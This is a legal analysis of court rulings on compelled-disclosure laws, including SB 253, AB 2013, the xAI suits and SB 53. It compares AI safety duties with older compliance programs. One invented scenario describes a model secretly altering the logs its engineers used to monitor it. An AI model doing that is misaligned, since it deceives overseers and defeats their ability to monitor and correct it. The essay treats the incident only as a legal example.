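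*Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026) reports that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the American Farm Bureau Federation and several California business groups sued over the state's climate disclosure laws, SB 253 and SB 261. They argued in a motion, quoted in the Climate Litigation Database's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez*, that the laws made companies "speak the State's preferred views on climate change". A federal judge in Los Angeles refused to block either law in August 2025. That November the Ninth Circuit put SB 261 on hold during the appeal but let SB 253 proceed, and the challengers withdrew a request to the U.S. Supreme Court.

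#### A company's own emissions

Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for the majority, held that the Scope 1 and 2 reports are commercial speech because they convey facts about a company's own operations that bear on investment decisions. She wrote that emissions disclosures "function like product warnings in capital markets", according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). A company with high emissions may be a riskier investment. The law does not require a company to accept blame, "assign moral significance to its emissions" or endorse California's climate policy. By contrast, the D.C. Circuit had found that the conflict-minerals rule made companies describe their products in a way that implied guilt.

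The majority then applied intermediate scrutiny and, as WilmerHale notes, did not decide whether the more lenient *Zauderer* test was available. California had substantial interests in giving investors accurate information and in reducing emissions. The court credited studies that found emissions fell by about 7% to 8% where governments required Scope 1 and 2 reports. The business groups argued that California could have limited the duty to publicly traded companies or estimated the emissions itself, but under intermediate scrutiny neither alternative was enough to defeat the law.

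The court rejected California's third asserted interest, preventing misleading speech. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the state had accused some companies of deceiving consumers when they advertised their environmental commitments. The court found no evidence that companies that discuss climate change routinely mislead anyone. It also did not consider it inherently misleading for a company to use green branding while lobbying against climate legislation. A state that defends an AI disclosure law by pointing to exaggerated safety claims should therefore expect to have to prove that developers have made them.

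#### Other people's emissions

The majority held that Scope 3 reports are not commercial speech because they concern the conduct of suppliers and customers. It therefore applied strict scrutiny, which the duty probably failed. The grocery chain would have to rely on figures from its ranchers or on industry averages, and the court thought neither was accurate enough to justify the burden. It also found the link between Scope 3 emissions and an investor's decision too weak and saw no evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions.

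The outcome depended a good deal on which test applied. The business groups suggested for all three scopes that the state could estimate emissions itself. This did not defeat the Scope 1 and 2 duties, but it counted against Scope 3, because strict scrutiny requires the state to use a less burdensome method if one would work. The state also had studies to support one duty and none for the other.

The court's reason for not treating Scope 3 disclosures as commercial speech is debatable. A large supplier's emissions can matter more to an investor than those of the company's own offices, for example if a carbon tax would raise the price of the supplier's steel. The court's concern about accuracy is stronger, because a company can't check someone else's figures.

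#### Predictions about climate risk

SB 261 failed in its entirety. The court described its reports as "subjective ideological assessments" and said the law made companies "answer a speculative and contested policy question" about climate change. According to Morrison Foerster, the court objected both to making companies predict uncertain matters, such as future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputation, and to requiring value judgments about how climate change should influence their business. The court applied strict scrutiny and found that California could instead have encouraged voluntary reports or regulated emissions directly.

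That last alternative may look odd, because capping emissions would burden a company more than requiring a report about them. It follows from the rule the Supreme Court applied to pharmacy advertising in *Western States*, that a government should regulate speech only if regulating conduct would not achieve its goal. The rule protects speech well, but it discourages legislatures from trying disclosure before harsher measures.

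The opinion does not make clear which of its two objections would have been enough alone. Regulators require banks to predict how many borrowers will default, with little opposition. Whether a grocery chain ought to sell less beef is a value judgment on which people divide politically. SB 261 involved both prediction and value judgment. A law that required only a prediction, on a less politically divisive subject, would be a harder test of the court's reasoning than SB 261 was.

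#### The partial dissent, and what remains open

Judge Mark Bennett, who had joined both of the 2024 rulings, agreed with the result on SB 261 and Scope 3 but would have blocked all of SB 253. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), he reasoned that a company's emissions report does not become commercial speech merely because investors might find it useful. This objection is serious, since investors might also find a chief executive's political views useful. The majority answered that the facts must concern the company's own operations and bear on capital transactions. The first condition sets a real limit, but the second excludes hardly anything because almost everything a large company does can affect its share price.

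The ruling is preliminary. The court decided which claims were likely to succeed, and the trial court has yet to rule on the merits. The trial court must also decide whether the Scope 3 duty can be separated from the rest of SB 253. If it can't, the Scope 1 and 2 duties could also be invalidated, although the statute has a clause providing for separation. The parties had until November 23 to ask for a rehearing. The first Scope 1 and 2 reports were due on November 10, the day after the decision. They go to the state's air board, which will publish the data, according to a second National Law Review article (2026).

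### Training data and *xAI v. Bonta*

The case closest to frontier AI concerns California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, and requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, counts 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal information, and when the developer collected them. The law has no size threshold, so it covers small companies as well as the dozen or so that the frontier laws reach. It has no penalties of its own, and the state would probably enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law.

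xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and has since become SpaceXAI, sued in December 2025. Its motion called the law a "content- and viewpoint-based requirement" that failed strict scrutiny, as Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reported. It also said that the law took its trade secrets without payment and was too vague.

In March 2026 U.S. District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI transparency law. He found that xAI had made only general claims about trade secrets and had not shown that its datasets differed from its competitors'. On the question of vagueness, he noted that the company used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint, according to Fisher Phillips' *Court Upholds California AI Transparency Law, Rejecting X.AI's Trade Secret Defense* (2026).

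His ruling on speech gave less comfort to California. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe three steps:

1. Strict scrutiny was the starting point for a duty to tell the public something, unless the speech was commercial.
2. The summaries were probably commercial speech, because they would help people compare AI models on the market. xAI argued that the real aim was to root out bias in training data, but the passage it relied on came from a supporter's testimony, and nothing in the statute mentions bias.
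3. *Central Hudson*, the intermediate test, applied instead of *Zauderer*. Bernal was inclined to think the summaries purely factual and uncontroversial, but the Supreme Court had used *Zauderer* only for misleading advertising, and this law was "even further afield" from that.

The third step matters in practice because, under *Central Hudson*, xAI can argue that the state demanded more than it needed. Bernal thought it was too early to settle that question and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later.

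The level of detail creates a problem for both sides. OpenAI's published summary groups its data into broad sources, such as public material, partner data, user information and synthetic data. An illustrator couldn't learn from it whether OpenAI used her drawings. A vaguer summary reveals less to competitors but also does less for the consumers California says it is helping. If the state demanded more detail to make the summaries useful, xAI's tailoring and trade-secret arguments would both be stronger.

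xAI appealed, and its opening brief called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. It asked again for strict scrutiny. In its reply it argued that even a partial list of sources could tell rivals what data to collect. California answered that the law compels facts that help consumers choose a product, which it called "classic commercial speech", as quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). It also said that xAI had not identified one trade secret it would have to reveal.

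Outside groups filed briefs supporting California. One, described in the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that a few companies control what the public can learn about these systems, and that people need the information as citizens as well as consumers. The second point could hurt the state, because the commercial-speech label depends on the information helping buyers, and a court is more likely to apply strict scrutiny to information whose main use is political.

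Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains why safety groups took an interest in a dispute about datasets. If the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to required disclosure of plain facts about a company's own product, few disclosure laws would survive, and frontier AI laws require much more than plain facts. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer for one of the groups, told Transformer he expected the courts to favor California but worried that repeated requests for preliminary injunctions could unpredictably halt and restart AI laws. Transformer also argues that even intermediate scrutiny would give companies stronger grounds to sue and could delay legislation.

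A three-judge panel heard the appeal on November 18, nine days after *Sanchez*. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges seemed skeptical of xAI and cited the court's rulings on drug prices and climate reports. Judge Danielle Forrest also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, a question close to the one xAI had raised with the Supreme Court in the drug-price case. Popular AI reported that the court had not published a decision as of November 28. Meanwhile, the summaries remain mandatory, and the trial court has paused its proceedings.

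### xAI's suit against Colorado

In April 2026 xAI also sued over Colorado's SB 24-205, which would have required more than disclosure. The law required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing. It also required documentation, disclosures and impact assessments, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Before xAI filed, the legislature had already postponed the law once, to June 30, 2026, and a working group had proposed amendments.

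Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026) describes two speech claims in the complaint. In the first, which resembles the California cases, xAI objected to disclosing how it reduces bias. In the second, it argued that Colorado would make it alter Grok's training and answers to suit the state's views on contested subjects. For the second claim, xAI relied on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create websites for same-sex weddings, and *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Court indicated that a platform's choices about which posts to show can be expression. The complaint also raised vagueness, equal protection and interstate commerce claims.

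No court appears to have ruled on those claims. The claim about altered answers is broader because it would protect how a company builds a model as well as what it publishes about the model. It is strongest for a chatbot that answers questions about history or race and much weaker for a system that scores loan applications, because a lender that rejects qualified applicants for their race is discriminating whether a person or a program makes the decision.

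### What separated the duties that survived

The table compares the seven reporting duties that courts have considered in the California and Oregon cases.

| Duty | Who receives the report | What the company must say | Whose conduct | Test and result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's risk assessment | State, on request, in confidence | Opinion on harm from content | Partly users' | Strict; blocked |
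| Content-moderation report | State, then the public | Policies and statistics in the state's categories | Company's treatment of users' posts | Strict; blocked |
| Drug-price report | State, then mostly the public | Costs, profits and reasons for an increase | Company's own | Intermediate; upheld |
| Scope 1 and 2 emissions | State, then the public | Measured or calculated quantities | Company's own, including energy it buys | Intermediate; in force |
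| Scope 3 emissions | State, then the public | Estimates | Suppliers' and customers' | Strict; likely unconstitutional |
| Climate-risk report | Public | Predictions and strategy | Company's own | Strict; likely unconstitutional |
| Training-data summary | Public | Sources and features of data | Company's own | Intermediate; in force, appeal pending |

Who received the report mattered less than one might expect from *Sindel* and *Full Value*, the earlier cases about private filings. The requirement for the most private report in the table did not survive, while several requirements for public reports did. In the Ninth Circuit, a state therefore cannot save a duty to give an opinion on sensitive content merely by keeping the opinion confidential. Confidentiality could still help with a different kind of assessment, given the court's remark in *NetChoice* about risks unrelated to disfavored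 speech.

A reporting duty could also survive when its subject was contested. People disagree about climate policy and drug prices at least as much as about content moderation, yet two of the three duties on those subjects that concerned a company's own facts survived. Courts objected when a duty made a company take a side or describe itself in terms that implied one. This is narrower than the reasoning in *NIFLA*, where the subject of abortion was enough to rule out *Zauderer*. The difference may be more about the test applied than about principle, because the Ninth Circuit upheld the drug-price and emissions reports under intermediate scrutiny and so did not have to find them uncontroversial.

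Courts upheld requirements to disclose facts more often than requirements to disclose judgments, but there were exceptions. Oregon could require a manufacturer to explain why it raised a price, which involves some judgment, while California probably could not require companies to report Scope 3 emissions, which are estimates of a physical quantity. The difference is whether the information is the company's own. A manufacturer knows its reasons for raising a price, but a grocery chain does not know how much methane a rancher's cattle produce. In these cases, companies lost every challenge to a requirement to report facts about their own products or operations.

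Seven duties are too few to show which variable matters most, because the variables tend to occur together. The children's assessment combined opinion, other people's speech and a contested subject, so its failure is weak evidence about any one of them. Most of the rulings are also preliminary, and a few judges issued most of them. A published forecast of whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon would separate the variables in a new way. It would concern the company's own product, which favors the state, but it would be a prediction under uncertainty, which counted against SB 261. The company would not have to state what its business ought to value, unless it also had to say how much risk to the public is acceptable.

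## What an unchallenged practice proves

Courts have never ruled on whether most of the older compliance programs compel speech. A state defending an AI law can cite the lack of rulings to argue that if writing a hazard analysis burdened a company's speech, some company would have complained by now. The argument has some force as evidence, but it isn't binding authority.

### Undecided points bind nobody

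A higher court's decisions bind lower courts only on the questions it decided. The rule comes from *Webster v. Fall* (1925), in which a member of the Osage Tribe sued the Secretary of the Interior over money. The U.S. Supreme Court would not hear the case without the Secretary as a party. It had decided some earlier cases without the senior official, but nobody in those cases had objected to his absence. The Court reasoned that questions that "merely lurk in the record" do not become precedent. It applied the same rule in *Cooper Industries, Inc. v. Aviall Services, Inc.* (2004), a dispute over the cost of cleaning up polluted land, and a federal appeals court quoted it in 2024.

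Suppose a chemical company had challenged a penalty for a missing hazard analysis in the Supreme Court in 1995, and lost because the Court thought OSHA had the power to require one. That ruling would not have affected a First Amendment argument made by another company the next day. Most of the older programs lack even a case of that kind. Where there was one, as in *Shultz*, the Court called the First Amendment claim premature.

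A federal rule's age does not protect it from challenge either. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the six-year period for suing over an agency's rule starts when the rule injures the plaintiff. A company founded this year could therefore challenge a rule from 1992.

### How the Supreme Court has used tradition

Long practice can still influence how a court reads the Constitution. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the government argued that videos of animal cruelty were unprotected speech because their harm outweighed their value. The Court refused to create a new category of unprotected speech on that basis. It allows the government to ban certain kinds of speech, such as fraud and defamation, because Americans have treated them as unprotected since 1791. The Court left room for categories that history supports but judges have not yet named. Compliance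 programs could hardly qualify, because the Bank Secrecy Act dates only from 1970. They also differ from the law in *Stevens* because they mostly require firms to write things rather than limit what people may say.

The U.S. Supreme Court treated tradition more favorably in *Houston Community College System v. Wilson* (2022). The college's board had formally censured David Wilson, an elected member who had repeatedly sued and criticized it, and he claimed that the board was punishing his speech. A unanimous Court observed that elected bodies had censured their members since colonial times, and that nobody had produced evidence that people widely thought purely verbal censure violated the First Amendment. In the opinion, excerpted in Open Casebook's *First Amendment*, the Court called settled practice "a consideration of great weight" and said that regular practice can settle the meaning of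 unclear constitutional terms. It then applied its ordinary test for retaliation and reached the same result, so the case does not show whether practice alone would have been enough.

The lack of challenges to censure in *Wilson* was unusually good evidence that the practice was lawful, because politicians censured for their speech had a strong motive to complain and an audience for the complaint. A bank's compliance officer has neither, so the lack of challenges to mandated compliance programs is weaker evidence.

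Steve Elster wanted to register "Trump too small" as a trademark for shirts and hats, but federal law bars registering a living person's name without consent. In *Vidal v. Elster* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that this rule depended on the content of the mark, which would normally make it presumptively unconstitutional. It upheld the rule anyway, because trademark law has always sorted marks by content and courts have long restricted the use of names. The Court noted in a footnote that the first federal trademark law, passed in 1870, drew no First Amendment challenge.

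Only five justices let history decide the case. Justice Barrett complained that the majority relied on "pedigree rather than principle". She also thought the history was weaker than the majority claimed, since a New York court in 1868 had let a company trademark "Bismarck" for paper collars while Bismarck was alive. She used history more narrowly, reasoning that because content-based trademark rules had not become a tool of censorship in more than a century, there was no need to presume them unconstitutional. She would then have asked whether the rule was reasonable given the purpose of trademarks. That approach suits compliance programs better than the majority's, because it depends on how a kind of law has worked and doesn't require a precise historical counterpart for each rule.

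The U.S. Supreme Court came closest to relying on an absence of lawsuits in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). Texas required websites with a large share of sexual material to check that visitors were adults. The Court upheld the law 6–3 under intermediate scrutiny, partly because strict scrutiny would endanger age checks in physical stores. The challengers' own lawyer knew of no lawsuit against those checks. The Court wrote that strict scrutiny "cannot apply" to laws that are traditional, widespread and not thought to raise a significant First Amendment issue.

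Two features of the case limit its value to a state defending an AI law. Age checks in stores rested on a 1968 Supreme Court decision that upheld a ban on selling sexual material to minors, so their legal support went beyond the lack of a challenge. Texas's law also still had to pass intermediate scrutiny, a stricter test than the one the lower court had applied, which almost any law passes. Justice Kagan argued in dissent that ordinary doctrine required strict scrutiny, SCOTUSblog reported. *Understanding Why the Supreme Court's Ruling in Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton Is Narrow* (Calvert, 2025) cautions against reading the decision broadly.

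### The argument from consequences

The reasoning in *Paxton* gives states a second argument, which does not depend on why nobody sued. If a developer wins on the theory that any duty to write about risk compels speech, that theory will also apply to hospitals, banks and chemical plants.

If strict scrutiny applied to the rule that a paper mill must analyze what could go wrong with its chlorine, OSHA would have to show that no alternative that burdens speech less would protect workers. The mill could propose voluntary analyses, more pipe inspections, or an analysis written by OSHA itself. The Ninth Circuit accepted a similar alternative, encouraging voluntary reports, when it ruled against California's climate-risk law. A clinic could make much the same argument about its memo on an unencrypted laptop.

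A developer might answer that hazard analyses would pass strict scrutiny because chemical disasters are so serious. The challengers in *Paxton* argued that age checks in stores would pass it too, and the Court was not persuaded. It said it had only once found that a law triggered strict scrutiny under the First Amendment and satisfied it, in a case about support for foreign terrorists. If courts upheld every familiar safety rule under strict scrutiny, the test would soon stop being strict.

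This argument is strong against a broad theory but weak against a narrow one. A court could strike down a duty to publish predictions without affecting requirements to keep unpublished documents. The Ninth Circuit did something like this in 2024, when it blocked the children's risk assessment requirement and distinguished ordinary privacy reports. Courts also sometimes accept wide consequences. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), Justice Kagan warned that the majority's rule would threaten reasonable sign ordinances in towns across the country, and the majority adopted it anyway.

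### Why nobody sued

The lack of a speech challenge is strong evidence that a duty does not burden speech only if firms would probably have sued had they thought it did. Suppose, for illustration, that a judge starts out thinking a duty is equally likely to regulate conduct or speech. She puts the probability of seeing no speech challenge in 30 years at 95% if the duty regulates conduct and 10% if it regulates speech. Thirty years without a challenge should then raise her confidence that the duty regulates conduct from 50% to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.10), or about 90%. But if firms had so many other reasons not to sue that the second probability was 60%, her confidence should rise only to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.60), or about 61%.

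At least four explanations fit the record, and more than one could be true of the same program.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| The duties regulate conduct | Firms that bring speech claims leave internal duties alone | Manufacturers attacked the "conflict free" description but not the duty to investigate suppliers |
| Firms had no wish to sue | A stubborn owner or a costly duty eventually ends the silence | Lake Butler raised free speech over a poster and a $50 penalty |
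| Speech law was narrower when the programs began | Challenges to old programs follow new Supreme Court rulings | Firms have attacked new risk reports since 2018, but no ruling on an old internal program seems to have followed |
| Other arguments were better | Speech claims appear when the other arguments run out | Companies fought data-security rules over agency power and fair notice |

The manufacturers' case is the best evidence for the conduct explanation. They already had a speech claim and good lawyers, and adding a challenge to the duty to investigate would have taken little extra work. They may have left it out because they thought it hopeless, or because they wanted to look reasonable.

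Lack of motive explains less than it seems to about why these programs went unchallenged, because the older ones cover thousands of firms and one obstinate owner is enough to start a case. But the owner also needs a lawyer who thinks the argument is respectable, and a lawyer in 1975 would have had little to cite. This relates to Schauer's point that coverage depends partly on legal culture.

The trademark law of 1870 illustrates the last explanation in the table. The Supreme Court struck it down in 1879 because Congress lacked the power to pass it, as acknowledged in the footnote in *Vidal*. Opponents with such a strong argument did not need the First Amendment, so the absence of a free-speech challenge is weak evidence about whether one would have succeeded. Justice Barrett pointed out another reason for the lack of such challenges in trademark history. Before 1868, the First Amendment did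 not limit the states, and there was no federal trademark law to challenge.

The comments that agencies collect before they adopt a rule are better evidence. Filing a comment costs little compared with suing, and trade associations tend to list every objection they can think of. A researcher could count how many comments on the SEC's 2003 rule for investment advisers mention compelled speech. A low count would weaken the idea that firms saw a burden on speech but didn't think it worth a lawsuit.

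Recent comments could show whether lawyers now see a free-speech problem, which old comments cannot. HHS's proposal on health records and FinCEN's on bank programs both came after *NIFLA* strengthened compelled-speech claims, and both affect industries with capable lawyers. If hardly any commenter raised free speech, the narrow doctrine of the 1970s would no longer be a good explanation for the silence.

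### How advertising came under the First Amendment

The history of commercial advertising is a reason not to trust a settled practice too much. In *Valentine v. Chrestensen* (1942), a man wanted to hand out advertisements on New York's streets for tours of a former Navy submarine. The city allowed only handbills of information or protest, so he printed a protest against the city on the back. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him, holding that the Constitution did not restrain the regulation of purely commercial advertising. Advertising was then more securely outside the First Amendment than compliance programs are today, because the Court had decided the point.

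That position lasted about three decades. Justice Douglas, who had joined the 1942 decision, called it "casual, almost offhand" in 1959. In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976), the Court struck down a ban on advertising the prices of prescription drugs and held that the First Amendment protects commercial speech. A drug retailer had challenged the same ban a few years earlier, mainly on other constitutional grounds, and lost.

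The plaintiffs who won in 1976 were consumers who wanted to know the prices. Many pharmacists had reason to like the ban because it spared them from competing on price, so their failure to overturn it showed little about whether it restricted speech. Large banks and device makers may similarly tolerate a compliance program that smaller rivals find harder to afford. But the ban gave customers a reason to sue by keeping information from them. A compliance program rarely withholds anything from outsiders, except where the law makes the plan secret, so there is no similar group to challenge it.

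Extending the First Amendment to advertising disrupted existing law less than it might have. Governments can still prohibit false advertising, and the Court soon settled on intermediate scrutiny for most limits on truthful advertising. The old practice of regulating advertising did not keep it outside the First Amendment, but it probably helps explain why the Court chose a milder test. Compliance programs could likewise become subject to First Amendment review under a milder test.

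### The weight a court could give the practice

Much depends on how broadly a court describes the tradition. A state would say that American law has long required firms that handle dangerous things to write safety plans. A developer would say that no law before 2025 required a company to publish forecasts about software that produces text. Both statements seem accurate. The majority in *Vidal* said that arguments from history do not usually require a "historical twin", which helps the state but leaves open how much the older laws may differ from the new one.

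The older duties were tolerable because they were tied to an activity that the government could regulate directly, and because the documents went mostly to managers and inspectors. They are reasonable precedent for an AI duty that shares those features, even though the technology is new. They are much weaker precedent for a duty to address the public, because the older programs seldom included one and firms often sued when they did.

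If a duty is of a familiar kind, a careful court could treat the practice as a reason to doubt any theory that would make the practice unconstitutional, and as support for finding that the duty burdens speech only incidentally. If the court still thought the duty regulated speech, the practice would support applying intermediate rather than strict scrutiny, as in *Paxton*. The state would then have to prove that its interest is real and that the duty serves it, and the age of the Bank Secrecy Act is not evidence of either.

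Trial judges in California must follow the Ninth Circuit's rulings on risk reports, regardless of what banks and chemical plants have accepted. The argument from long practice could therefore matter more in New York and Illinois.

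## Comparing the AI duties with the older programs, one by one

Suppose Tamarack, an invented AI developer in California with $2 billion in annual revenue, trains a model large enough to fall under the laws of California, New York and Illinois. In its framework, Tamarack promises to ask every new model 200 expert-level questions about making biological weapons, and to add safeguards before release if the model answers more than 120 correctly. The new model answers 134 correctly. Tamarack builds a filter to block dangerous requests, stores the weights on servers where two employees must approve every copy, and posts its framework and a summary of the risks on its website. A month later, Tamarack discovers that the model, while maintaining the company's software, altered the logs engineers use to monitor it, and reports this to California's Office of Emergency Services.

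Each of these steps has a different counterpart in an older industry. Courts have rarely ruled on free-speech challenges to those counterparts, so the last column of the table rates only how well each counterpart supports treating the AI duty as a rule about conduct.

| Duty | What Tamarack does | Closest older program | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a framework | Sets a limit of 120 correct answers | Investment adviser's compliance manual | Moderate |
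| Follow it | Adds the filter before release | The SEC's enforcement of those manuals | Strong |
| Test | Asks the 200 questions and attacks the filter | Chemical hazard analysis and device testing | Fairly strong |
| Secure weights | Requires two approvals for every copy | Health and financial data security | Strong |
| Report to the state | Describes the altered logs | Bank reports to the Treasury | Strong for physical harm, moderate for deception |
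| Undergo an audit | Opens its files to an outsider, in Illinois | A bank's independent audit | Strong, except for publishing the result |
| Publish | Posts the framework and risk summary | Securities disclosure | Fair for facts, weak for forecasts |
| Be able to shut down | Keeps a tested way to disconnect the model | Wiretap access in telephone networks | Strong for the capability, weaker for an order to use it |

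### Writing a framework and following it

If Tamarack released the model without the filter, California could fine it for breaking its framework. The fine would punish conduct, namely a release that Tamarack had promised not to make. Tamarack's best objection would be that the state was punishing it for its own words, since a rival that promised less would not be fined for the same release. But the law often attaches consequences to promises. The SEC, for example, can penalize an adviser for ignoring a manual that the SEC required it to write. Tamarack also remains free to change its limit.

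The duty to write the framework is harder to defend. An adviser writes policies to avoid breaking a statute that already prohibits fraud, but no statute contains the rule that Tamarack's 120-question limit is meant to enforce. Tamarack could argue that California has made it write an essay on an assigned subject. California would reply that the text instructs employees when to stop a release. That is a good answer for the 120-question limit, but a weaker one for the parts of a framework that only describe how the developer "approaches" a topic, because a company writes those parts to inform readers, not to instruct its staff.

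A recent ruling gives developers another argument. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Keeps California's Captive Audience Ban on Ice* (2026) describes a California law that barred employers from punishing workers who refused to attend meetings about the employer's religious or political opinions. California said the law regulated only discipline. In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that it regulated speech, because whether an employer had violated it depended on what the employer said. The court applied strict scrutiny because the law singled out certain subjects and speakers.

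That test separates Tamarack's two duties. An official can learn whether Tamarack followed its framework by comparing the release with the test log, but he has to read the framework and judge its content to learn whether it is adequate. Developers could add that SB 53 singles out a subject (catastrophic risk) and a class of speakers.

Read literally, though, the test would protect a chemical plant's hazard analysis as speech, because an inspector has to read the analysis to tell whether it is complete. The court was reviewing a restriction on what employers could tell their workers about politics, so a state could fairly ask later judges to apply the reasoning only to similar laws.

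### Testing a model for dangerous answers

A chemical hazard analysis and a biological-weapons test both look for ways a product could kill people, but they differ mainly in how the harm occurs. Chlorine injures anyone who inhales it, while Tamarack's model would contribute to an attack by giving someone information. The test must therefore examine the information the model provides, and in this it resembles the children's assessment that the Ninth Circuit blocked in 2024.

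The state has three replies. First, Tamarack violates a duty to test by not running the test, whatever answers the model would have given, so the duty restricts no answer. Second, the danger is practical help with a crime, not an opinion that might offend or mislead. SB 53 excludes information that is available elsewhere in much the same form, so Tamarack's testers have to assess how much the model adds to what an attacker could find with a search engine. Third, some dangers involve no reader, as when a model breaks into a computer network on its own.

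These replies are good enough to make the older testing rules useful precedent, although SB 53 does not require any particular test. Tamarack had to run the 200 questions because it had promised to.

The replies are weaker for the conclusions drawn from the test. Tamarack can count 134 correct answers, but there is no agreed way to turn that score into an estimate of risk. That becomes a legal problem when the state compels the company to state its conclusion.

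### Whether weights and answers are speech

A developer could object more broadly that a model is itself expressive, so every duty concerning it burdens speech. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* rejected that argument in 2024, while California was considering SB 1047. The writers disagreed about whether the bill was good policy but agreed that the First Amendment objection was weak. They argued that no human writes a model's weights or can read them, so the weights carry no message from one person to another.

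They thought the same was true of most answers. Developers design general models to produce nearly any statement, including many that nobody at the company knows or believes. A chatbot may name Paul as the best Beatle even if its user and everyone at OpenAI disagree. They accepted that a law forbidding models to criticize the government would be unconstitutional. They regarded models as tools for expression, which get some protection, but less than speech itself.

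Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, made a different distinction. They considered whether the government could license AI models and concluded that courts would probably protect the training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss with each other, but not the weights, which are instructions to a machine.

Their main precedent is the case of Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as an academic project. Federal arms-export rules required a license for such software, and he argued that this restricted his freedom to teach and publish. A trial judge and the Ninth Circuit sided with him in the 1990s, but the appeals court did not extend its reasoning to object code, the version of a program that only a machine reads. Mark and Scher think weights resemble object code. They acknowledge the ruling is not binding.

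Mark and Scher partly agree with the developers about answers. They expect courts to protect text that a person creates with a model as that person's own speech, even if the model garbles the intended message. They also cite the law professor Eugene Volokh, who points out that the Supreme Court has protected even foreign propaganda because Americans have a right to receive it. On that theory, people who read a model's answers could have a free-speech claim even though the model has none.

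xAI has gone further. In its suit against Colorado, it claimed that the state would compel its speech by making it alter Grok's training and answers. That claim has more force than Lawfare's account allows where a company has deliberately shaped an answer. Nobody at OpenAI may have views on the mating habits of the corn rootworm, another of Lawfare's examples, but a developer that trains its model to take a certain line on a historical dispute can reasonably call the result its own.

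For most of Tamarack's duties, however, this debate matters less than either side suggests. None of the three state laws prescribes which answers a model may give. Even if a court treated every answer as speech, Tamarack could test the model and secure the weights without changing any answers. Lawfare's argument also doesn't help a state defend a duty to publish. Humans write a framework for others to read, so the publication duty needs a separate defense whether or not weights are speech.

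The debate would matter much more if a state required developers to train models to refuse certain questions, or banned the release of any model that scored too high. Lawfare compares safety rules to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is valid even though it temporarily prevents protesters from burning effigies. Mark and Scher use the example of a skyscraper, whose plans convey ideas among architects and engineers but whose functional parts, such as the fire exits, get no First Amendment protection. They admit that critics may find it harder to separate function from expression in a language model, because its function is to produce language.

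They expect courts to treat licensing as an administrative prior restraint and probably to allow it. Secrecy rules for AI research would face a much harder test, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

### Securing the weights and keeping a shutdown control

Tamarack's two-person rule for copying weights is the easiest duty to match with an older program. An inspector could check compliance by asking one employee to try to copy the file alone, and would not need to read anything the company had written about risk. Unlike patients' records, the weights are Tamarack's own property, but a state may care about what a thief could do with them, which is also why nuclear plants have guards. Even if a court decided that weights are speech, the duty would only help Tamarack keep private something it had chosen not to release.

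Tamarack must have a shutdown control only if its framework promises one. The wiretap rules are a good precedent for requiring one. Having the control would not take away a service that users read and write with. That objection, the strongest one, applies only to an order to use the control.

### Reporting the incident and opening the files

Most of Tamarack's incident report just states facts, like a bank's currency report. But to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, Tamarack must tell the state that the model's deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

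That is close to an admission that the product is dangerous. Sokhansanj and Arnold, whose article the Institute for Law & AI republished, suspect that judges are more cautious about disclosures that suggest a product is harmful, or that undercut the company's own message, than about those that only explain how it works, though they note that this is not a formal rule. The state can reply that banks confidentially give officials similar opinions in suspicious activity reports, though neither *Shultz* nor *Sindel* tested that duty. The objection would be much weaker if someone had died, because the report would then rest on an undisputed event.

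Only Illinois law imposes an audit duty on Tamarack, starting in 2028. Banks must also arrange independent audits of their programs, and a company that lets an auditor read its files is not being forced to speak. Tamarack's best objection is to having to publish, within 30 days, a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report, which could conclude that Tamarack broke its promises. A bank's anti-money-laundering audit goes only to the bank and its examiners, so it is no precedent for making a company publish an auditor's criticism of it.

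Public companies publish their auditors' opinions on their accounts, but for the benefit of investors. Illinois could also argue that readers will know whose words they are reading. Its case is weaker on the summary, if Tamarack has to write it. The state could remove most of the problem by publishing the redacted report itself.

### Sorting the clauses of SB 53

Of the AI duties, publication has the least support from the older programs and the most recent case law against it. But SB 53 compels more than one kind of statement, so the table compares what Tamarack has to publish with the closest duty that federal courts ruled on from 2024 to 2026. The ruling on training-data summaries came from a trial judge, and xAI has appealed it. The others came from the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal trial courts in California.

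| Clause | What Tamarack might write | Closest earlier duty | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about a new model | Release date, languages, intended uses | Training-data summary | Good |
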